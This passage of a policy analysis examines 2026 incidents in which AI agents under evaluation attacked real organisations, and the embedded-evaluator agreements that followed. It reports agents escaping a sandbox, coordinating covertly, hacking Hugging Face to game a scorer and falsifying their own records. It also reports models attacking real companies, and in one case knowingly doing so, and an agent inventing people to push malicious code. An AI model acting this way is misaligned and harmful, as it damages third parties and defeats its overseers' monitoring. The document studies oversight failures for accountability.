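Required testing is popular too. Carnegie Endowment (2025) surveyed 1,601 adults in California and found that they wanted the government to make AI companies test their most advanced systems for safety. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) cites a Carnegie survey from that spring in which roughly three in four Californians supported this. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet "independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development",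 and 9 percent opposed it.

The wording of a question can raise these figures. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a poll of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, in which 89 percent wanted companies to have their most powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment". The other 11 percent were opposed, so the question apparently had no option for people who weren't sure. It also didn't mention cost or delay, though Quinnipiac's question did and support was nearly as high.

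Polls by advocacy groups should be read with more care, because the groups choose the questions. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (AIPI, 2026) found that voters preferred required review before release to voluntary review by nearly three to one. One question in AIPI's June 2026 poll first told respondents that the federal government had been working with major AI companies to let government experts test the most advanced AI. Most respondents had probably never heard of this arrangement, and the description may have made it sound more established than it was.

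### Who should do the testing

Fewer polls ask people to compare possible testers. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall, 2025) reports one that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. Gallup surveyed people from 25 April to 5 May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals* (2026). Verasight asked about the government and AI companies, and Fox News asked voters to choose between the technology industry and several parts of government.

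| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Who should test and evaluate the safety of AI systems before release? | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| Verasight | Who do you trust more to determine whether a model is safe? | US government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough to say 56% |
| Verasight | Who should have the final say if the government and AI companies disagree over safety? | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% |
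| Fox News | Who should oversee AI? | Technology industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24%, the president 11% |

The Gallup answers add up to 157 percent, so people could choose more than one tester. At least 20 percent must have chosen both independent experts and the government, so the 24-point gap between the two doesn't mean most people want to keep the government out. Many may want outside experts to run the tests and the government to set the rules. In the same survey, 54 percent said the government should write rules for AI companies.

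In the Fox poll, state governments, Congress and the president together got 61 percent. The industry ranked first only because the poll listed those three separately. The poll also asked about oversight, which is broader than testing. Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked who should decide how such systems develop. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations all ranked above the companies.

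Independent experts have an unfair advantage in these comparisons because the phrase describes what people would like a tester to be, whereas the government and Anthropic are real organisations with records that people can dislike. The Gallup question did not specify who would pay the experts or whether a company could choose them. A better poll would use the wording "independent experts" for half of its respondents and "experts whom the AI company chooses and pays" for the other half. If support were much lower in the second group, the 72 percent would not count as support for client-pays evaluation.

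In Verasight's poll, 89 percent of respondents supported independent review, but more than half said they didn't know enough to say whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more. Among those who did choose, about two-thirds trusted the government more. The question compared the government only with the maker of the model and didn't offer an outside evaluator as an option.

Stated trust is also a poor guide to what people do. In the Pew survey, 49 percent of adults used AI chatbots, although 40 percent of all respondents thought AI would harm society. People may ignore an evaluator they say they trust, or rely on one they distrust because they have no alternative, as investors did with the rating agencies after 2008. Polls also don't measure how much people would give up for better checking. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, judged that AI was only about the fourth or fifth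 biggest influence on voters in the November 2026 elections.

A poll can't establish that an evaluator deserves trust, because most people can't see the tests that AI evaluators run or judge their methods. The parents who welcomed the polio vaccine in April 1955 couldn't see or judge the testing behind it either.

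## How evaluators performed in the AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI models attacked real companies and members of the public during tests of their hacking ability. The testers were the frontier developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, a private evaluation company called Irregular, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They were testing agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own using tools such as a command line. Most of the tests ran without some of the usual safeguards so that the testers could measure the models' full capabilities. The evaluations themselves caused the harm in these incidents, whereas failed evaluators in other industries had usually approved something dangerous.

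### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 8 July, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, escaped their closed environment. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs an online library of AI models and datasets. The tests were internal, so OpenAI was responsible for monitoring the agents.

OpenAI had already missed several warnings, according to its technical report of 26 August. In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes on an internal system, and some reached the internet. An internal team saw some of this at around the same time. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of the internal system. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, although the managers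 responsible for detecting incidents did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in itself. On 16 July it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert about agents inside OpenAI's network started a separate investigation. By 20 July staff had found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced while dealing with the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

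OpenAI took about nine days from the start of the break-in to learn that its own agents were responsible. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) judged OpenAI's monitoring inadequate and noted that the company had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents.

### The outside investigation

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outsiders examine what the agents had done. Two staff members of the non-profit METR and one person from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices. They planned to stay two days but spent six over three visits, because OpenAI invited them back when they found gaps in the data. They interviewed nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' private reasoning. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random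 and tried to trace each to its sender. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents that sent well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

OpenAI did not pay for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but the report disclosed about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. The investigators could not query the main model involved or look through OpenAI's systems themselves.

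About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many agents had started looking for ways to cheat because their tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its problems are impossible.

The investigation also changed the explanation of the attack. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) had announced that the agents broke in to get the test's answers. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding each other. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a check.

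Some agents also learned to falsify parts of their own records. The investigators found deliberate falsification in about 7 percent of the transcripts, all of it small-scale and easy to spot. Greenblatt, the Redwood member of the team, added in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that the agents were mostly trying to deceive the scorer and rarely seemed to want to deceive humans.

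#### AI agents as investigators

The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and listed this among the main limitations of their work. They had little choice, because many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Even if each were only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one transcript and 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work, to read them all.

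The investigators' AI agents made mistakes that the humans didn't catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and in one case played down an obviously malicious act. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied, but admitted that they might not have noticed if it had.

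#### What OpenAI kept control of

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and agreed seven questions with METR in advance. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in had gone, how well OpenAI had investigated it, or whether the planned repairs were adequate. An outside judgement on those matters would have shown much more about OpenAI's performance. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to 30. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted a removal.

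METR said that its work depends on good relations with developers and that it did not want to make them regret inviting investigators in. It admitted that these concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

The investigation was still much better than relying on OpenAI's account alone, and it was quick. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, covering the causes in training and the proposed remedies, could take weeks or months. A narrow first report followed by a full one would have been a sensible compromise.

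### The tests involving Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. All three happened in or around a test environment that Irregular ran, and each led to a break-in at a different real organisation. Anthropic told Irregular and began contacting the victims on 27 July, and it published its findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins.

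Anthropic's instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In fact the machines were connected, because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular. The models responded differently as they came across real systems:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It got into a database with several hundred rows of real data, and it carried on after recognising that the company was real.
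- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers. It considered whether the internet it was using might be real, but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
- An internal research model broke into one company's application, then realised that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped, but warned that three uncontrolled incidents were weak evidence.

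Spot checks would have been unlikely to find the troubling runs. There were only 6 among 141,006, so a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing at least one. But Anthropic found all of them within two days of starting a systematic search, so it could have found the first ones months earlier with records it already had.

On 6 August, The Information reported that a Meta model had exploited a weakness in another company's service during a test by Irregular, and Meta then confirmed it, according to Fortune (2026). The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta attributed the model's internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular. As of mid-September, the company was promising to publish more after its investigation, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*.

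Willison (2026) quotes a further disclosure, apparently by OpenAI, that a model attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target. The test environment was again open to the internet by mistake. When several developers rely on one contractor, a single error can spoil all their tests, much as one downturn exposed years of bad credit ratings at once.

#### How the companies divided the blame

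Anthropic wrote that both it and Irregular could have checked the internet connections beforehand and watched the logs more closely, but it planned its repairs as though it alone were responsible. In its public statement, Meta blamed its contractor for the misconfiguration. Anthropic's position is more convincing, because a developer that runs a powerful model in someone else's test environment has good reason to check whether that environment is closed.

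Irregular accepted some responsibility. The company confirmed in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that unintended internet access had led some models to attack real systems. Johnson (2026) reported in *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* that the company also defended internet access as necessary for testing hacking skills fully.

A critic told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that an outside reader could not disprove anything in Irregular's account. Irregular gave no dates for the repairs, did not name anyone responsible for them and set no standard for judging them. It insisted that it had no active problems while its own audit was still going on. Outsiders could judge Irregular mainly from what its clients chose to publish, and Anthropic published far more than Meta did.

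### The UK institute's own incident

AISI doesn't depend on fees from developers, but it still caused an incident of the same kind. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a system where AISI was testing agents. Staff stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour.

AISI had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* identified 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 runs between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

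Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the difference in rates doesn't show that Mythos 5 was seven times as likely to misbehave.

This time, AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools and the test would resemble a real attack. It admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. Faulty instructions also led some agents to treat the task as unsolvable within its limits. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute acknowledged in its technical report that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online.

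The dates suggest another weakness in how evaluators shared warnings. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and by 24 July Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 had released malicious software during a test. AISI's agents began misbehaving the next day. Neither Anthropic's post nor AISI's mentions a warning between the two. Airlines and nuclear plants have long had ways to share news of faults quickly, and AI evaluators would have benefited from one here.

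AISI announced that its staff must now justify giving a test internet access and that it is adding tighter network limits to its hacking tests. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test, checking that tasks have a permitted solution, and searching past tests for similar behaviour. These measures address the causes AISI identified, but its report includes no results from them.

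### Who failed and who noticed

The incidents differ most in how long the testers took to find out what their agents had done.

| Incident | Who was responsible for watching | Who noticed first | Time before the tester knew | Who told the public first | Outside investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | Hugging Face | About 9 days | Hugging Face | METR and Redwood, with a narrow scope |
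| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic and Irregular | Anthropic | About 3 months for the earliest | Anthropic | Anthropic in talks with METR |
| Meta's test | Meta and Irregular | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | The Information | Not disclosed |
| UK tests | AISI | AISI | About 3 days | AISI | AISI planned one by METR |

The Hugging Face attack was mainly the failure of the developer, OpenAI, which ran the tests, received the early warnings and restarted the work. The private evaluator and its clients share responsibility for the Irregular incidents, because Irregular ran an environment with an unintended connection and at least one client had records that would have revealed the problem. In the British case, the public evaluator was at fault for a risk it chose to take.

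AISI noticed the problem sooner than the others, stopped its tests quickly and gave a detailed account. This is only weak evidence in favour of public evaluators, because AISI's general security system happened to detect the data transfers, and a less conspicuous agent might have continued for longer. AISI and the developers both lacked effective monitoring of the agents while they worked, so moving the tests from a private body to a public one would not have fixed that weakness.

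There are also few investigators. OpenAI used METR, and Anthropic and AISI both wanted METR to review their incidents, so it is becoming the usual investigator for both developers and the government. METR has relevant experience, but it is small and may not have enough people for every investigation, and there may be nobody else able to notice its mistakes.

### Whether checks before release could have helped

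An ordinary pre-release check would probably not have prevented these attacks. About 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule requiring such checks would not have applied to it. The other attacks happened during the kind of evaluation that the rule would require.

Earlier tests might have revealed that the models would break rules. But a test of one agent would have missed much of what happened at OpenAI, where agents divided up the work and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. To see this, an evaluator would have had to test many agents together in an environment secure enough to contain them.

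Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, had argued in May that outside evaluators need deeper access to models, including their internal workings, because a model may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Anthropic's incidents show nearly the opposite problem, since two of its models did real damage while believing they were in a simulation. Both problems make it hard to predict from a test how a model will behave elsewhere.

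Apollo Research has also argued for outside review of how developers train their models. It thinks a specialist reviewer could pool experience from several companies and publish conclusions without revealing secrets, though it accepts that developers know their own training better than any outsider. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it would be an obvious candidate for the work. Still, the OpenAI case supports the argument, because agents were leaving each other notes during training two months before they attacked Hugging Face. A reviewer working inside the company might have seen those notes in May.

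It is less clear whether that would have stopped the attack. OpenAI's own staff saw some of the signs in May and traced an alert to the hacking tests in June, but the tests continued. An outside reviewer would also have needed the power to stop the tests or a way to reach someone who would stop them.

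## Voluntary agreements between AI developers and outside evaluators

In September 2026, less than three weeks after the reports on the Hugging Face attack, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Such "embedded" evaluators have access to a developer's internal models, records or staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving a team of them "ongoing, employee-like access" and named METR as one possible evaluator. The team would verify that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "a great idea" and said "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

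In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei described the evaluators as permanent and wrote that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims.

He cited bank supervision as a precedent, but the examiners who work inside the biggest American banks are public officials. The bank doesn't choose them, can't send them away, and is legally required to show them its records. An embedded evaluator gets only the access the developer agrees to give, so the value of the two pledges depended on the contracts that followed.

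### Accenture at Anthropic

On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators would test models and their safeguards and assess alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended. They would have access comparable to an employee's, follow decisions about how Anthropic builds and releases models, and speak directly to its staff. Anthropic said many details were still open, including how the evaluators would report their findings.

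Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, more than the PCAOB's 2026 budget. This expectation is not a binding promise, though, and some of the money may go to training and tools that have little to do with examining Anthropic.

Anthropic chose Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation under a client-pays arrangement. It pays Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

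Accenture was also already a business partner of Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Anthropic's Claude models. Accenture earns money by helping other companies use Claude, so a damaging report could hurt its own sales. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. It would therefore have much the same conflict of interest if it evaluated OpenAI.

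An evaluator has less financial incentive to fail a developer honestly if it also does other business with that developer. Suppose a firm earns 10 from evaluating a developer and would lose 100 in work of all kinds if a false pass were exposed. If an honest fail would lose it only the evaluation contract, honesty pays when the chance of exposure is at least 10 percent. If it would also lose 40 from other business with the developer, the chance has to be at least 50 percent. Arthur Andersen had this conflict as Enron's auditor because it also did other business with Enron.

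Anthropic's policy proposals are stricter than its contract. The Decoder reports that the company wants the law to require large developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, a requirement Accenture would be unlikely to meet. Anthropic also proposes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that developers can't choose a lenient one.

There is still a case for starting with Accenture, because it is large enough to begin quickly and no public fund existed to pay anyone else. The deal also isn't exclusive. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, Anthropic said it might add other evaluators within weeks and was discussing pilots that non-profits, including METR, would fund themselves. Those pilots would be a useful check on Accenture if the non-profits evaluated some of the same models.

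### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI had already tried embedding evaluators on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site and that the researchers used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive material from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what it had removed.

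On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. A separate assessment will cover monitoring.
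- Transluce, a research group that builds tools for examining AI systems, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will analyse them during training.

These tasks cover models in training or in internal use, which is a sensible choice after the Hugging Face attack.

Apollo Research published the most detailed terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. If they all work full time, that is about 500 working days combined, while the investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent at most 18 at OpenAI's offices.

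The team will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The other three depend on the last, because finding no subversion means little if the monitoring couldn't have detected it. OpenAI will provide unreleased models, copies saved at different points in training, relevant training data, and records of how its staff intervened. Apollo Research had asked for similar access in its earlier case for outside review of training, which also covered how a developer responded to warning signs.

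#### What Apollo can publish

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions, which is a clear improvement on the summer pilot.

The rule on conversations is more restrictive. If an engineer tells an assessor that a team switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from a gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

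This protects OpenAI against rumours and honest mistakes, which is reasonable, but an assessor's best leads may never reach the public if no record supports them.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Accenture at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Monitoring of internal agents | Models, alignment and safeguards | Four claims about subversion |
| Duration | Three weeks | Investment planned over five years | Four months |
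| Records | Internal code and documents | Comparable to an employee's | Selected models, code, data and logs |
| Staff | Some technical staff | Direct contact promised | Staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Publication | Broad summary | Not settled at announcement | Two reports |
| Developer's power to redact | Yes, and evaluators can't disclose the cuts | Not settled at announcement | Yes, but Apollo can explain the effect |

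METR has more freedom than in August, when it and OpenAI agreed on the questions in advance. OpenAI selected the training run, but within it METR can set its own priorities and decide which searches and experiments to try next. On 14 October, METR published a proposal for assessing developers' safeguards, and OpenAI has provisionally agreed to have its monitoring assessed along those lines.

Goodfire's role is the least like an independent evaluator's. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a company that might sell itself to a developer still has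 a reason to stay on good terms with it.

### Employee-like access

The critics mainly complained that these terms fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, which includes her remarks, also reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

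Apollo may suggest interviewees, but OpenAI selects them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Suppose that 10 of a developer's 1,000 technical staff know about a problem and the developer approves 50 people for interviews. If it chose them at random, the chance of including at least one of the 10 would be about 40 percent. The chance would be higher if the developer approved the people who know most about the subject, and lower if it avoided those likely to complain.

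Apollo has asked for more access than it got. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo wants the same access as an employee, including to records that a developer would prefer to hide, so that its assessment can be truly independent. In the article, John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group, gives the example of a model that does well on a shutdown-resistance test because its developer trained it to pass that kind of test. An evaluator can only find this out from the training data. Apollo's agreement should give it such data where it is relevant to subversion, though OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

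OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a process for getting formal statements about things they learn informally.

OpenAI is right that standards are lacking, and Anthropic had written the same in September. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes general principles for reporting evaluations and refers to existing guidance from NIST, the American standards agency. But these principles don't specify which staff an embedded evaluator may interview. The weakness in OpenAI's answer is that Altman had already set a standard by promising employee-like access. Someone who could discuss work only with approved colleagues and couldn't use Slack would not have the access of an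 ordinary employee.

Protecting trade secrets is a better reason for some limits. CNA cites an earlier Reuters report that AI companies fear evaluators could take their secrets to competitors, and METR deals with both OpenAI and Anthropic. But someone who can read source code and training data has already seen some of the most valuable secrets. Restricting conversations protects them less than restricting what evaluators can copy or take away, and it does more to keep problems hidden.

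Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily and the partners were credible. He also concluded that they did not fulfil Altman's pledge, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention. Both judgements seem right, since the agreements are much better than OpenAI's earlier arrangements with outsiders but much narrower than what Altman promised.

#### The dismissed safety staff

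In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. Two of them linked the dismissals to contact with outside evaluators, and OpenAI denied the connection. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement he wrote that Altman's promise had been "an awkward overpromise" and that the company now wanted to abandon it quietly.

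Outsiders can't tell from these competing accounts why OpenAI dismissed them. Whatever the reason, the access terms that Apollo published largely support Korbak's criticism of those terms.

Even if the dismissals had nothing to do with evaluators, they could make the evaluations less useful. An employee with bad news now has to consider what happened to Korbak and the rule that OpenAI must be told about any serious conversation with someone it has not approved. Some of Boeing's certification staff similarly feared speaking up. A contract could reduce this fear by letting evaluators keep some conversations confidential and requiring the developer to tell them when it dismisses someone they have interviewed.

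### How the evaluators are funded

On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They said that, at a minimum, frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with those developers, and no payment should depend on its findings.

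Accenture fails the second condition but may meet the third, since a fixed fee doesn't depend on what the evaluator reports. But a client can still choose another evaluator next year, as Gujarat's factories could under the old system, so the evaluator has a reason to avoid displeasing the client. A rule against payment for favourable findings is therefore too weak unless someone other than the developer decides who gets the next contract.

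METR avoids the problem with fees by taking no money from AI companies or their executives. But David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. These ties don't show that METR's findings are wrong, but a shared outlook can affect judgement without any payment, as it may have done at Germany's accounting panel before the Wirecard scandal. An evaluator with different connections could help by repeating some of METR's work.

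Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation, such as an employee who owns shares in OpenAI, from its evaluation of that organisation. This doesn't remove Apollo's own interest in being invited back. Apollo has described the pilot as a first step towards broader access, so it has a reason to be tactful in its first two reports.

Donations also have drawbacks. A developer with billions in revenue gets a service that a charity pays for, and the charity can afford only a limited number of staff. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations. Few other organisations currently have the skills, and donations alone seem unlikely to pay for enough new ones.

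### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

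The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it contains no penalties, no certification process and no federal agency to supervise companies. The Accord also does not specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring the most lenient auditor it can find and agreeing on easy tests.

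Officials met the companies on 3 December to set deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company was to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing controls, including some to stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls were to be in place by 31 January 2027. The companies would also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

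These dates make the Accord easier to enforce through publicity, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has named its auditor, but they don't improve the audits. The order is also awkward, because the companies were to hire their auditors a month before agreeing on minimum standards for the controls the auditors would check. OpenAI has presented its November agreements as part of its work under the Accord, but they cover only specific questions about certain models and would not by themselves amount to an audit of all its controls.

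In 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration that included internal and external security testing. A review by MIT Technology Review, cited in FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, found progress on testing but more work to do on public reporting and on ways for outsiders to report problems. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 companies whether they would keep the commitments. Only some explicitly said they would, and Anthropic declined to comment. Voluntary promises can therefore lead companies to do more testing, but they seem less effective at getting companies to publish the results, and companies may feel less bound by them when the government changes.

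### A self-regulator for AI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for the AI industry modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit, funded by its members, that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine them or ban them from the business. It is a stronger model than the word "self-regulator" suggests, because the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join and the SEC oversees its rules and decisions.

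An AI body without that legal backing would be closer to INPO, which inspects nuclear plants but relies on an insurer and a public regulator to give its criticism weight. AI developers also have less reason than power companies to be strict with each other. A serious accident at one developer could lead to strict new laws for all of them, but competitors would also gain some of that developer's customers.

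The six companies promised much less than this in the Accord. They agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. These meetings could produce the shared standard that OpenAI says is missing. But if only six large companies write the standard, it may suit them better than it suits the public or smaller competitors, which is the danger Stigler described. Coordination also raises legal problems, and Amodei acknowledged that some of the forms he wanted would need government support.

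### The seven conditions applied to AI

The table rates the agreements on the seven conditions used earlier for the historical cases. The ratings are again judgements, and they describe the arrangements as announced.

| Condition | Accenture at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| System blamed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Credible successor | Partly | Yes | No |
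| Technical capacity | Partly | Partly | No |
| Secure funding | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Access and legal powers | Partly | Partly | No |
| End of client choice | No | No | No |
| Published results | Not settled | Partly | No |

People blamed the whole system partly because the developers did. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

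In all four historical successes, the successor was credible and had the technical capacity to do the work. In AI, different organisations have these strengths. METR and Apollo have the better claim to credibility, but they are small. Accenture has the money and staff, but it sells Claude to its own clients. Its credibility would improve if it gave up that business or if someone other than the developer chose and paid it. METR and Apollo mainly need more people, and money can help with that, but training enough specialists will take time.

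The agreements improved most on the condition of access. OpenAI gave outsiders more access in November than it had in the summer, and it did so in signed agreements. Apollo responds to a refusal, though, by reporting it publicly. That puts some pressure on a company that cares about its reputation, but it wouldn't stop a training run that Apollo thought dangerous. Amodei likewise lists verifying, assessing and reporting as tasks for embedded evaluators, but doesn't include any power to halt anything.

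In all three arrangements, the developer still chooses its evaluator. Well-chosen evaluators can do good work under this system, as American auditors seem to have done since Enron. But a public supervisor has inspected those auditors, whereas these agreements rely on the evaluators' own standards and on whatever readers can learn from redacted reports.

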